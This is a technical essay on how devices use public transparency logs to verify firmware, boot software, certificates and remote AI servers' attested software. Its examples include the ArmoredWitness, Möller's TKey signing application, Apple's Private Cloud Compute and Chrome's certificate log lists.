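In secure boot, a computer starts with code in read-only memory, which verifies the signature on the next program, the boot loader, before running it. The boot loader does the same for the program after it, and so on until the operating system is running. The Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot*, a set of requirements for data-centre hardware, requires a first stage that nobody can change. Secure boot requires only valid signatures, but a few devices also require proof of public logging.

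### The ArmoredWitness and its manifests

The most complete example is the ArmoredWitness, a small device that Google's TrustFabric team gave to 15 custodians to cosign other people's logs. A device with secretly altered firmware (its built-in software) could cosign both versions of a forked log. The project's documentation, *Transparency*, explains that the team therefore enters every firmware release in a public log.

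The device runs three programs in turn. A boot loader starts the operating system, which starts the applet, the program that does the witnessing. For each release, the log contains a manifest, a signed description of how to build the firmware. One from the project's test log looks like this, with the long values shortened:

```
component                  TRUSTED_APPLET
git
   tag_name                0.3.1709910063-incompatible
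   commit_fingerprint      9651fc25...
build
   tamago_version          1.22.0
   envs                    address and key of the log,
                           keys for checking firmware, ...
output
   firmware_digest_sha256  lLPLT5TO...
```

— signature of the build system
```

Anyone can download the source code with that commit fingerprint, build it with the same compiler and settings, and compare the hash of the result with the one in the manifest. A program called `verify_build` does this for every new entry. This lets a monitor trace the firmware to its source code, whereas a Sigsum entry contains only a checksum. The settings include the public keys that the firmware will trust, so anyone can see from a release's manifest whether it trusts a different log. Barisani points out in *Armored Witness* that reproducible builds and a log together let people verify firmware even on locked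 hardware.

### Checks before an update and at every start

The device looks for updates in the firmware log. When it finds a newer operating system or applet, its updater puts together a proof bundle, which contains the firmware, its manifest, the manifest's position in the log, an inclusion proof and a checkpoint. Before writing the new firmware to storage, the operating system checks that

1. the checkpoint has the right format and a valid signature from the expected log,
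2. the inclusion proof leads from the manifest to the root hash in the checkpoint, and
3. the hash of the firmware matches the one in the manifest.

If any check fails, the device rejects the update.

ArmoredWitness' *Device Firmware Verification Tool* (2025) shows a real bundle for an applet whose manifest was the newest of 50 log entries. The inclusion proof has three hashes, which cover the entry just before the manifest, the 16 entries before that, and the first 32.

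The device stores the bundle beside the firmware so it can repeat the check offline at every start. The processor's read-only memory verifies the boot loader's signature. The boot loader then checks the operating system's signatures and proof of logging, and refuses to start it if either is invalid. According to ArmoredWitness' *armored-witness-boot* (2024), the boot loader has four values built in for this check: two public keys for the operating system's signatures, the log's public key and the log's name. The operating system checks the applet in the same way. To prevent rollback, the firmware also halts if it is older than the newest version that has started successfully.

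None of these documented checks requires a cosignature, even though the device's purpose is to provide cosignatures. The checkpoint in the printed bundle has only the log's own signature. A thief with the firmware keys and the log's key could therefore sign a private checkpoint for malicious firmware, and the device would start that firmware. An earlier witness network monitored the ArmoredWitness log, as Transparency.dev notes, but the device doesn't check for the witnesses' signatures. To check them at startup, the boot loader would need the witnesses' keys, and the device's updater can't replace the boot loader if those keys change.

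Custodians can make up for some of this with a tool called `verify`. The custodian unplugs the device, moves a switch on the underside and connects the device to a computer. The computer starts the device with a recovery program, so the installed firmware doesn't run and can't interfere. The tool then copies all three programs and their bundles, verifies them, and checks that the stored checkpoints are consistent with the public log. A private checkpoint would fail this last check. In a sample run, the boot loader's checkpoint covered 42 entries, the operating system's 49 and the applet's 50, and all three were consistent with the public log, which had 50 entries at the time.

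The team wrote the tool partly to guard against its own members, who could use a secret version of the program that sets up new devices to install firmware that accepts unlogged updates. A custodian who runs `verify` would catch this, but nothing forces custodians to run it.

### Why the position of the check matters

Google built an earlier demonstration of the same idea, with a device that exists only in software. Its instructions, *Firmware Transparency* (2025), ask the reader to play an attacker who can write to the device's storage:

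| Attacker's step | Result |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the firmware with a malicious version | The device refuses to start because the firmware's hash doesn't match the manifest |
| Put the new hash in the manifest | It refuses because the manifest's signature is no longer valid |
| Sign the altered manifest with the stolen key | It refuses because the inclusion proof doesn't lead to the root hash |
| Publish the malicious firmware in the log | The attacker gets a valid proof, but a monitor finds the entry |

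Ordinary secure boot would have failed at the third step. In the fourth step, the monitor recognises the malware because it contains the word "H4x0r3d". Real malware would be much harder to recognise, but the firmware's maker could still notice a release it hadn't made.

This demonstration's update installer also requires proof that the log has only grown since the last update. A new device has no earlier checkpoint to compare against, so the first installation fails unless the user overrides the check with `--force`.

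The check on the imitation device is in simulated read-only memory, so the attacker can't remove it. Google's version for real hardware is weaker. It uses the USB armory, a computer about the size of a memory stick, whose processor has permanent code that Google can't change. Google's *USB Armory* therefore puts the check in the first boot loader, which is on the same memory card as the proof bundle and the firmware. Someone who can overwrite the firmware can also replace the boot loader with one that skips the check, which Google calls an "obvious shortcoming". For a production system, Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* expects the check to be in read-only memory or somewhere similarly secure.

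The ArmoredWitness uses a version of the same hardware, but its read-only memory checks the boot loader's signature. To remove the logging check, an attacker therefore needs the boot loader's signing key as well as access to the device's storage. The read-only memory doesn't check that the boot loader was logged, so an attacker with both can install an unlogged one, which can skip the checks on everything that runs after it. The team logs its boot loaders, but only the custodian's tool verifies this.

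Putting the whole check in read-only memory would close this gap, but then nobody could fix mistakes like the ones in Go's check. A designer of an AI accelerator would also have to choose between closing the gap and keeping the check fixable.

Even a perfect check during startup covers only what the computer loads. Mullvad's *System Transparency*, a design for servers, requires each stage of startup to verify the next with keys from both the server's owner and a log. It also forbids images that allow open-ended remote access, such as through SSH. Otherwise the owner could start a logged image, connect remotely, and change how the server handles users' data without creating a log entry.

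### Requirements on the logged statement

The ArmoredWitness doesn't evaluate the build settings in a manifest. A Go library called boot-transparency would let a boot loader set conditions on what signers claim about a program, but its documentation, *boot-transparency* (2026), warns that the repository contains "incomplete and non-working code".

The documentation gives an example policy for starting Linux. The kernel, the core of the operating system, must be at least version 6.14.0-29 and have a certain protection against memory errors switched on. Neither the kernel nor the small file system it loads first may be "tainted", a label Linux uses for kernels running unsupported modules, among other things. Two trusted signers must have signed the statement containing these claims.

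The boot loader would verify the inclusion proof and the cosignatures, compare the hashes of the files it is about to load with those in the statement, and then compare the statement with the policy. It could do all this offline.

The example requires signatures from two signers, who vouch for the software, so one stolen signing key is not enough to authorise a bad kernel. It requires a cosignature from only one of two test witnesses, which do not vouch for the software.

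Such a policy could reject a genuine, logged kernel that is too old or lacks a protection, whereas a check of only the signature and the log would accept it. But the library doesn't verify the signers' claims about how they built the kernel, so if both signers lie about the memory protection, the boot loader will accept the kernel. A monitor could expose the lie by rebuilding the kernel from source, if the build is reproducible.

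The library's most likely first user is go-boot, a program that starts operating systems on ordinary PCs and servers and runs on UEFI, their standard firmware. Barisani and Bianco's 2025 talk, *Implementing transparency in UEFI boot managers*, presented their work on adding logging checks to go-boot. The checks have not yet reached users. In June 2026, Barisani's *go-boot* still listed support for boot-transparency as "planned for future releases", and the changes in usbarmory's *go-boot v1.9*, released in September 2026, don't include it.

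Once the check exists, it will run only if the computer starts go-boot. Barisani shows how to add go-boot to a computer's boot menu. If that menu also has an entry that starts Linux directly, a user can avoid the check by choosing that entry. To prevent this, the computer's secure boot would have to accept go-boot and reject other boot loaders.

### A key that signs only logged files

Möller's workaround for hardware that can verify only ordinary signatures is to have the signing device check for proof of logging instead. He described the application that does this, called "signed-if-logged", in October 2025.

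Companies often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, which signs data without revealing the key. An intruder can't copy the key but, as Möller points out, can still make the module sign anything by taking over the connected computer. His application runs on a Tillitis TKey, a small USB device, and refuses to sign a file without a valid Sigsum proof.

To set it up and sign a release, the owner goes through these steps:

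1. The owner loads the application onto the TKey from a connected computer.
2. The computer sends the application a Sigsum policy, a list of submitter keys (the keys allowed to sign log entries) and the type of signature wanted. The application derives its signing key from these.
3. The owner reads out the matching public key and installs it in the computers that will check the firmware.
4. For each release, a developer signs the file with a submitter key, submits the signature to a Sigsum log and receives a proof.
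5. The computer sends the file and the proof to the TKey. The application verifies the proof against the policy and the list of submitter keys.
6. If the proof is valid, the application signs the file. The owner can also make it wait until someone touches the device.

The result is an ordinary signature, which existing firmware can check.

The way the application derives its key prevents an intruder from weakening the policy. The TKey has a built-in secret that no application can read, and it uses this secret to give each application a secret of its own:

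```
app secret  = hash(built-in secret, app code,
                   optional user secret)
digest      = HMAC-SHA256(app secret,
                   signature type || submitter keys || policy)
signing key = derived from digest
```

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash that depends on a secret key, so someone without the app secret can't compute the digest. Suppose the policy requires two of three witnesses, and an intruder on the connected computer loads a policy that requires none. The application will sign unlogged files, but with a different key, which the company's computers don't trust. The key also changes if the intruder adds their own submitter key or alters the application. Harmless edits to the policy file, such as a new comment or a different order, don't change the key because the computer first converts the policy to a standard form.

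The same property makes maintenance awkward. If the owner fixes a bug in the application or replaces a witness that has shut down, the signing key changes, and every computer needs the new public key. Each TKey also has its own built-in secret, so a replacement for a broken one can't produce the old key. To prepare for that, the owner would have to install the public keys of at least two TKeys from the beginning.

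The application takes up 80,500 bytes and fits in the TKey's 128 KiB of memory. About two fifths of it is tables for the two kinds of signature it can make. Verifying a proof and making an ECDSA signature, a type common in existing systems, takes about 15 seconds. This is too slow for a busy signing service, but the delay would hardly matter to a company that releases firmware once a month.

The checking code comes from a library that Möller and his colleagues are still developing. The library has 1,374 lines of C, not counting comments, blank lines, or the cryptographic functions, which come from a separate library. The file for handling policies has 452 of those lines, and the file for hash tree calculations has 99. The code is short enough for an outsider to review, which matters for any device that must keep working with the code it shipped with.

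This is still a prototype, and it can't yet make RSA signatures, which Möller says would help with keys for UEFI's Secure Boot. RSA keys are slow to generate, and the existing code for them is hard to fit on the TKey. Tillitis is developing a faster device that could make this more practical.

### Trusting every device or one signing device

Both approaches require evidence of logging before a computer runs new firmware, but they place trust in different parts of the system:

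| | Check on every device | Check on the signing device |
|---|---|---|
| What each computer stores | Checking code, a policy and keys for signers, logs and witnesses | One ordinary public key |
| What a thief with a submitter key also needs to get hidden firmware accepted | Keys of a log and enough witnesses | The same, or the secret inside the signing device |
| What a change of witness requires | A new policy on every computer | A new public key on every computer |
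| What a user can verify | The proof, on the user's own computer | That a release is in the log, but not that every signature required a log entry |

The main danger of the signing device is that one successful attack defeats the check everywhere. Someone who extracts its signing key can sign any number of files without logging them. Every computer that trusts the key will accept those files, and monitors won't see them. If each computer does its own checking instead, breaking into one defeats the check only on that computer.

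Outsiders also can't tell from a public key whether it belongs to a TKey running Möller's application. A dishonest company could generate an ordinary key, keep a copy, and claim that the key came from such a device. Customers would have to watch the company set up the device, or trust someone who did. The approach therefore works well for a company that wants to protect itself from intruders, but much less well for one that must prove to others that it can't sign in secret.

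Tillitis, which makes the TKey, belongs to the same group of companies as all three witnesses in Sigsum's production policy. Someone who used the TKey with that policy would depend on this one group for both the signing device and the witnesses.

The two approaches can also be combined. If a company signed its boot loaders with a key like Möller's, and the processor's read-only memory trusted only that key, even the first replaceable program would need a log entry. The boot loader could then verify full proofs for everything after it. This would close the gap in the ArmoredWitness if the processor could check a type of signature that the application makes.

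Möller also wrote an application that protects a log's own key. It stores the latest checkpoint it has signed and requires proof that the log has only grown before signing another, so an intruder who takes over the log's server can't use the key to sign a fork. The application is smaller, at 55,300 bytes, and signs in about 0.7 seconds. It doesn't protect against someone with physical access who can copy the TKey's storage and restore it later.

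### Pixel phones do not check the log when they start

Google keeps a public log of the system software for its Pixel phones, from the Pixel 6 onwards, but the phones don't refuse unlogged images. At startup, Android Verified Boot checks the software's hash and signature. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) says that most owners will never need to check the log as well. If a thief signed a malicious image with Google's stolen key and installed it on one phone, the phone would start it even if the image wasn't in the log.

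Each log entry contains the name of a software version and a hash of the data that Verified Boot uses. To check a phone, the owner connects it to a computer, reads these two values from the phone and runs a verification program. The program tries to prove that the values are in the log and prints `OK` or `FAILURE`, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*.

Both values come from the phone while its software is running, so a malicious system could report the values of a genuine one. Google recommends a fuller procedure to owners who want the highest confidence.

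The log still makes attacks riskier. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* notes that publishing to the log is a separate process from signing, so a stolen signing key isn't enough to create an entry. If a security researcher finds a Google-signed image that isn't in the log, that is a sign something has gone wrong. But an attacker who targets one ordinary owner can reasonably expect that the owner will never check the log.

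In 2026, Google extended logging to its own Android apps and to the parts of Android that it updates separately from the rest of the system. *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*, from Help Net Security, reports that the program covers Google's production apps released after 1 May 2026 and that Google is working to include other developers. Google calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because even an internal test version can carry a valid signature. davek writes in *Binaries Under Doormats* that independent witnesses check the log. To check whether an app is in the log, users and researchers have to run a public tool themselves.

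## Phones that check the logged software of remote AI servers

Pixel phones start without checking Google's log, but Apple says iPhones check a log before they send a request to one of its AI servers. The largest AI models don't fit on a phone, so they run on servers, which have to decrypt a request to answer it. An encrypted connection therefore protects the request only on its way to the server. What happens to it after that depends on the server's software, so the phone has to check which software the server is running.

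### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a server's hardware hashes the software it is running and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a secret key that the software's operators can't read. The signed statement also includes a public key that belongs to the running software. A phone checks the signature, compares the measurement with the ones it accepts, and encrypts its data with the public key. If the hardware works as intended, only the software that the phone accepted can decrypt the data.

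The phone still needs to know which measurements to accept. If the company that runs the servers sent each phone a list, it could add the measurement of a malicious version to one person's list without anyone else seeing it. This is much harder to do if the phone accepts only publicly logged measurements. Attestation also doesn't rule out flaws or backdoors in the software (*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain*, 2024).

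### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple introduced its service in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the phone itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which the servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips. A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple enters the measurements of all the code in a new release in a public log.
2. A node starts the release. It runs only code that Apple has signed, and its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads a list of permitted code that nobody can change while the node is running.
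3. The node provides an attestation of its measurements.
4. The phone asks for nodes, and a load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, suggests a few that are probably free.
5. The phone checks each node's certificate, which Apple issued for that particular piece of hardware, and checks that the attested measurements match a release in the log.
6. The phone encrypts the request, then encrypts the request's key separately for each node that passed.
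7. A node decrypts the key and the request, sends back an answer and deletes the user's data.

Suppose an employee with access to Apple's signing keys builds a version of the node software that saves a copy of every request, and installs it on a node. The hardware reports the altered version's measurements, which match no release in the log, so the phone doesn't encrypt the request's key for that node. If the load balancer sends the request there anyway, the node can't read it. To read requests, the employee would first have to add the altered version to the public log, where others could find it.

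Apple also tries to prevent anyone from steering one person's requests to a particular node. The phone connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address, and the load balancer gets no information that identifies the user. Someone who took over a single node would therefore receive a small share of all requests, but couldn't choose which users they came from.

### Withholding data instead of execution

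The boot loaders in the previous section refuse to run unlogged software, but an iPhone can only refuse to send data to a server that runs it. Such a server can keep working and can read requests from any client that doesn't check its software.

Whoever controls the server can't remove the phone's check. An attacker who can write to a device's storage may be able to replace the boot loader that does the checking, but an intruder in Apple's data centre has no access to the user's phone. However, a boot loader computes the software's hash directly, while the phone relies on measurements reported by the server's hardware. Someone who extracted a node's attestation key could sign the measurements of a logged release while running different software.

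A phone's refusal also does less harm than a boot loader's. If the phone finds no acceptable node, the user goes without an email summary, whereas a computer that refuses to start is useless until someone repairs it. But the phone must refuse before it sends a request, because it cannot take back data that has reached a bad server. A boot loader that has accepted bad software can still reject it at the next start if it receives a stricter policy.

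### What the log commits Apple to, and what it leaves to trust

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of its log entry or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can then compare the image with the logged measurements.

An iPhone doesn't wait for Apple to publish a release's image, so it may send data to the release for almost three months before anyone outside Apple can inspect the software. During that time, outsiders can see that the release exists, but they can't tell from its measurements what it does. A malicious release could take users' data and be withdrawn before its image was due. Apple would then have to publish the incriminating image or visibly break its promise to do so. That is a strong deterrent for a company that wants to keep its reputation, but it doesn't help people whose data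 has already been taken.

The user also has to trust Apple because it makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the log and writes the phone software that does the checking. If Apple certified a key created outside a real node, whoever held that key could sign the measurements of any logged release, and the phone couldn't detect the deception. Apple could also show one phone a private version of the log. Apple's description of the check doesn't mention cosignatures from outside witnesses, which would help guard against this.

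Apple has procedures to prevent false certificates. Staff photograph each node's components at high resolution before sealing it, several teams compare records when it arrives at the data centre, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls on preparing nodes for service. These measures should make it difficult for a few employees to cheat, but nobody can verify them from a phone. The system as a whole protects users much better against an intruder or a rogue employee than against Apple itself.

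### What outsiders have tested

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced tools that anyone with a suitable Mac can use to examine the service. Users can list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, and download a release and run it in a virtual machine, with small changes to the startup process and the kernel. Apple also released the source code of some components, including the program on the phone that enforces the logging check. The company offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

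At least one researcher has found a serious flaw this way. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a vulnerability that could compromise the service's privacy guarantees, in the program that sets up a node when it starts. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The phone's check does not protect against such a flaw, because the flawed program was part of the software Apple had published. But the researcher could find it only because Apple makes that software available.

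In the most detailed outside study, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the programs that handle requests on a Mac and an iPhone. They confirmed that these programs use Apple's published protocol and identified the one that sends requests and validates the nodes' attestations. The device decides whether to use a server without telling the user, so most people would have no chance to intervene if this validation failed.

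Their experiments, however, were mostly about a different safeguard. Each device has a long-lived token, which shows that it may use the service, and exchanges it for one-time tokens that accompany its requests. The tokens are meant to prove this without revealing who the user is. The researchers altered them and watched what happened:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens from another Mac, or a mixture of both Macs' tokens | Requests still worked, although Apple's documentation says that a one-time token must come from the accompanying long-lived one |
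| The same one-time token used again | It worked between two and five times |
| The long-lived token replaced entirely with zeros | The service refused the request |
| Only the long-lived token's type, random number and signature replaced with zeros | The request still worked |

Dittmar and colleagues don't report trying to make a device accept a node whose software was missing from the log. Their study is good evidence that devices follow the general protocol, but not that they refuse unlogged software.

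The last result in the table is a reason to test the logging check directly. Apple's published source code for the nodes verifies the long-lived token's signature, yet the live service apparently skipped that step. The source code of the logging check could likewise differ from what an iPhone does. Someone could perhaps test this on a Mac with its system protections switched off, a setup the researchers already used, by corrupting the evidence of logging for a genuine node and seeing whether the Mac still sends its request. Using a genuine node matters because the Mac might refuse an imitation for another reason, such as a missing certificate.

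The researchers also note that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the node software from source code and get the same binary. An entry in Apple's log therefore identifies only a compiled program, whereas an entry in the ArmoredWitness log also identifies the source code. Experts can analyse compiled programs, as the bounty shows, but this takes much longer than reading source code.

Each device keeps a record, which its user can view, of the server software it has dealt with. Comparing such records with the public log could expose a private version of the log, but only if victims think to do it. The checkpoints that Go users can upload have the same limitation.

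### Apple's check on other companies' hardware

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that it would also run the service in Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new nodes have Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips for the AI models and Google's Titan security chip, so Apple no longer makes all the hardware whose reports the phone relies on.

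Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the service's requirements haven't changed. Every component, from the firmware to the applications, is supposed to be open to verification, and Apple will still publish all the binaries. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices "will only trust PCC software that is cryptographically approved by Apple". This approval is not quite the same as an entry in a public log. The requirement of verifiable transparency implies that the phone still checks for both, but the announcement doesn't describe the check on the new nodes step by step.

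For components that someone could use to steal data, the attestation depends on at least two hardware keys from independent vendors. A thief who extracted a secret from one company's chips therefore couldn't fake the whole attestation. In this respect the new nodes may be safer than the old ones, where everything depends on Apple's hardware. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the service, to make it harder for someone to add a tampered server unnoticed.

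At the announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer. It also promised an updated security guide and access to live nodes in a research mode. Until outsiders have used that access, the main evidence for the claims about the new nodes is Apple's own statements.

Some requests involve several nodes. An updated version of Apple's guide has a chapter on how nodes validate one another's attestations on behalf of the user's device, according to a contents list published by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. The phone then relies on the first node to refuse the others if necessary. This is reasonable as long as the first node's software does this properly, since the phone has checked which software that node runs.

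### Google's confidential federated computations

Google has designed a similar check so that it can learn from data on many phones, for example how often people use certain words, without seeing any one person's data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted data and a program on attested hardware keeps the keys. The paper calls this program the ledger, though it isn't a public log. Other programs can decrypt the data only if the ledger authorizes it.

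Each upload is tied to an access policy that lists which programs may process the data and how many times. A policy might allow one program to select part of the data once, and a second to sum the results from many phones and add enough random noise to hide each person's contribution. The policy limits the number of runs because someone who could repeat the calculation with fresh noise could average the noise away.

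Before uploading, the phone checks the key-holding program's attestation and the policy. In the simplest version, it compares both with a separately received list of approved hashes and records what it accepted. A user can inspect that record, but someone might have to inspect every phone to find all the programs and policies that phones could accept.

In a section added in March 2025, Eichner and colleagues solve this problem with Sigstore's log, Rekor. Google signs each approved version of the key-holding program and each approved policy, and publishes the signatures in Rekor. A phone can then require an inclusion proof for both before it uploads anything. Anyone who monitors the log for Google's signing keys can find every program version and policy that such a phone could accept. Google must log the policies as well as the program, because otherwise it could run the genuine program and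 give one phone a policy that lets an unsuitable program read that phone's data.

This design has two advantages over Apple's. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log, so Google can't create a private version by itself. The source code of the programs that matter for privacy is also public, with instructions for rebuilding them, so outsiders can check what a logged hash stands for. Apple does more against physical attacks. It assumes that someone may break into a node's hardware, and limits how many requests one node can read, while Eichner and colleagues don't address physical attacks because they know of no remedy.

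The paper also acknowledges that a phone can rely on an inclusion proof only if it trusts how the log's operator handles its signing key. As with any proof that lacks cosignatures, someone with both Google's signing key and the log's key could get a phone to accept a policy that no monitor would ever see. The paper suggests that phones could require signatures from several parties, such as an independent auditor who has examined the program, so that Google's key alone could not approve a program. Google's production system did not yet require these additional signatures. The paper doesn't propose adding witnesses.

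## When the list of trusted logs goes out of date

Browsers, boot loaders and phones can check evidence of logging only if they already have the public keys of the logs and witnesses they trust. These keys don't stay in use forever. New certificate logs replace old ones about every six months, according to Google's *If your app relies on a 3rd-party CT enforcement library*, and IPng plans to change its witnesses' keys every year. Operators also shut down or have keys stolen. If a device keeps the same list for long enough, it will receive genuine evidence from logs and witnesses that aren't on it.

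### Chrome's 70-day limit

Google publishes a signed list of the logs that Chrome recognises. O'Brien (2021), in *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome & Changes to CT Enforcement Window*, explains that the list gets a new timestamp every 24 hours even if nothing else has changed, and that Chrome looks for a newer copy several times a day. Before version 94, released in 2021, Chrome got a new list only when the browser itself was updated.

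If the newest list of trusted logs on a computer is more than 70 days old, Chrome stops requiring signed promises from logs (SCTs) and checks certificates as if the logs didn't exist.

The limit allows Google to introduce new logs without breaking websites. Suppose Google adds a log to the list on 18 October. By 27 December, 70 days later, every copy of Chrome either has the new log in its list or has a list so old that the browser no longer requires SCTs. Certificate authorities can then use the log without worrying about browsers that lack its key. Two of Google's logs followed this timetable in 2025, according to *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*.

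If Chrome failed closed, a laptop switched off for three months would refuse every public website when it was turned back on, possibly including the one with the update. Google strongly encourages other programs that check for SCTs to adopt a similar time limit. Firefox's limit is the same length. *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy* (Tong, 2026) found no equivalent in Apple's policy.

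Failing open also gives an attacker a way to switch off the check. Someone who controls a computer's network can block Google's update servers for ten weeks and then use an unlogged certificate. This could work against a desktop computer that stays on that network, but probably not against a laptop that its owner takes to other networks. Anyone who can set the computer's clock forward 70 days can skip the wait.

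This is a reasonable compromise for a browser, since an attacker still needs a certificate from a trusted authority, and a browser that has gone ten weeks without updates probably has other known security holes. But the rule would be useless on an air-gapped device, because whoever carries data to the device could disable the check by never bringing a new list.

### The Symantec failure of 2016

Chrome once failed closed by mistake, soon after Google began requiring SCTs for Symantec's certificates. The requirement started with Chrome 53 and covered certificates issued after 1 June 2016, according to CIO's *Chrome bug triggered errors websites using Symantec SSL certificates*.

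At that time, Chrome stopped trusting its built-in list of logs ten weeks after Google built that version of the browser. Versions 53 and 54 then recognised no logs but still required SCTs for Symantec's new certificates, so they rejected even those that had been properly logged.

The messaging service Matrix was among those affected. On 14 November, its notice *SSL issues with Chromium* (2016) told users that older browsers could no longer connect to two of its websites. One of these browsers was Chromium 53, which the operating system Ubuntu installed by default. Chromium's developers had changed the code on 12 November so that browsers with an expired list would ignore the failed check.

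The correction didn't reach everyone quickly. Many Android apps display web pages with a component called WebView, which had the same bug. The Chromium Projects' *WebView FAQ for Symantec Certificate Transparency Issue* gave 27 December 2016 and 7 January 2017 as the dates when two existing builds would start to fail. Google released a new WebView about every six weeks, so devices that installed each update never reached the ten-week limit. Amazon's Fire tablets and other devices outside Google's app store depended on their makers for a correction, and app developers could only ask their users to update. Tencent Cloud reported that most users in China couldn't reach the Chrome servers that delivered the automatic fix, and advised them to upgrade to version 55.

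The danger of failures like this is also why Chromium limited the check to official builds of Chrome. Google couldn't guarantee that copies of the code in other companies' products would receive new lists.

### Apps that used Chrome's list

Android had no built-in logging check for apps until version 16, so some developers added one with the open-source library appmattus/certificatetransparency. One person maintains the library in his spare time, according to *When log list users go bad* (DeBlasio, 2025). Apps that use it download Chrome's list whenever they start and crash if the list isn't in the expected format.

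On 15 February 2023, Google withdrew version 2 of the list, which used an older format. Android banking apps from the supplier Central 1 could no longer find the list and refused to load. According to Central 1's *Unable to access Android App due to Certificate Verification Error* (2023), the outage lasted 8 hours and 20 minutes, until Google restored the list. Apps that were already open kept working because they checked the list only at startup. Google had announced the withdrawal in November 2021 and had postponed it once.

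The next failure began on 21 June 2025, when Google added the company Geomys to version 3 of the list as a log operator that had no logs yet. The library couldn't read an operator with an empty set of logs. In *Recent change in log list v3 broke log list parsing*, a discussion started by Jeffrey (2025), several developers reported that their apps had stopped working. Google added a fake log the same day to make the list readable again. DeBlasio says the failure affected tens of millions of users and names McDonald's, UPS and Deutsche Telekom among the companies whose apps broke. Central 1 reported in *Access issue with Android app* (2025) that its apps had failed again.

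These apps also restricted what Google could do with Chrome. Each change to the list might break software that Google had never approved, and delaying a change could leave Chrome's users with an outdated list.

### Frozen lists and mimic logs

In January 2026, DeBlasio (2026) announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that Google would separate Chrome from apps that use its log list without permission. Chrome still receives the live list, while Google's servers try to recognise the other apps and give them a frozen copy with no new logs. In the frozen copy of version 3, the words "DO NOT USE THIS LOG LIST" replace the version number.

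As the logs on the frozen lists close, developers will become unable to get SCTs that these apps accept. According to Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists*, this will affect certificates that expire on or after 1 January 2027 for apps using the version 2 list, and on or after 1 July 2027 for apps using version 3. Both dates assume that no log closes early.

For apps that nobody can update in time, Google added two "mimic" logs to the frozen lists. Each mimic is a key pair without an actual log, and Google has published both private keys. A developer can use them to sign two SCTs, then have the server send the SCTs with its certificate or ask a certificate authority to embed them in it. The app finds two valid SCTs from logs on its list and connects.

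An attacker can do the same with an unlogged certificate, even if the app's developer has never used the mimics. The attacker still needs a certificate that the app otherwise trusts, but the logging check no longer adds any protection. It is hard to blame Google for this, because refusing every connection would have protected users from unlogged certificates but made the app unusable.

The hardest cases are devices that nobody has switched on yet. 方一格 (2026), in *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT*, wrote for an unnamed Android device maker that had built the library into its system software in 2021. Ordinary app updates couldn't replace the library, and many of the devices were still in customers' warehouses. The company had seen the problem on only about 2,000 devices so far, but claimed it could affect millions. It asked Google to add current logs to the version 2 list, and Google refused.

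The company then asked Google to delete the list. Its app refused to connect if the list contained too few suitable logs, but skipped the check if the server replied that the list didn't exist. The company now wanted every device to fail open in this way. DeBlasio refused this request as well, because deleting the list in 2023 had broken other apps in a way that their developers couldn't repair. Several people in the discussion welcomed the mimics instead.

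Google also planned deliberate outages to warn developers it couldn't contact. Between 1 July and 1 November 2026, it would occasionally reduce the frozen lists to the two mimics for up to four hours, at most once every two weeks. Apps whose servers already sent SCTs from the mimics would keep working, and the others would fail. In June, 方一格 (2026) asked for an exemption in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*. DeBlasio declined, partly because Google could judge the effect on users only from the company's own assurances. In the same discussion, Rob Stradling of the certificate authority Sectigo doubted that any authority would be ready by 1 July to embed the mimics' SCTs with Sectigo's new tool.

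As of early October 2026, public reports of how these outages went are hard to find, and it isn't clear how many apps they interrupted or how many developers responded.

### Sigstore's changing logs

Sigstore plans to replace its new log regularly. Each log has its own address, which includes the year, and Sigstore will stop accepting entries in the old log shortly after opening the next. Sigstore forbids developers of client programs to hard-code an address. Connected programs get the current addresses and keys through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing signed updates.

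An isolated computer has only the trusted root file that someone last brought to it. The file never expires, so the computer keeps checking against it, whereas Chrome stops checking when its list is out of date. GitHub explains that newly signed files continue to pass until Sigstore changes its keys, which it typically does a few times a year. After that, the computer refuses genuine new files. It also still accepts signatures that depend on revoked keys, so it can let bad files through.

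### Old proofs and new policies

The opposite problem arises when the verifier's policy is up to date but the proof is old. Suppose a Tillitis TKey leaves the factory with a Sigsum proof for its software, cosigned by witnesses A and B. While the device sits on a shelf for three years, B shuts down, and the program customers use to check their devices removes B from its policy. When someone buys the TKey, the program recognises only A's cosignature and will reject the genuine device if it requires two.

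Sigsum's named policies can avoid this problem. Rudberg explains that the contents of a released policy should never change, so a proof that passes once will keep passing under the same name. When the witnesses change, Sigsum publishes a new policy under a new name and keeps the old one. The program can check the TKey under the policy from the year the TKey was made.

But every old policy the program accepts gives an attacker another set of keys to target. A former witness may guard its retired key less carefully, or sell the computer that holds it. The program also must not let the proof determine which policy applies, since an attacker would pick the weakest. It could instead select the policy using a serial number, for example, or the maker's signed record of when it made the device.

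### Five years without a new list

Suppose an isolated device receives its last list in October 2026 and nothing else until October 2031. By then, every log and witness on the list may have changed its keys. The device's owner wants it to accept a program that a new log recorded last week and an older program with a proof from 2026.

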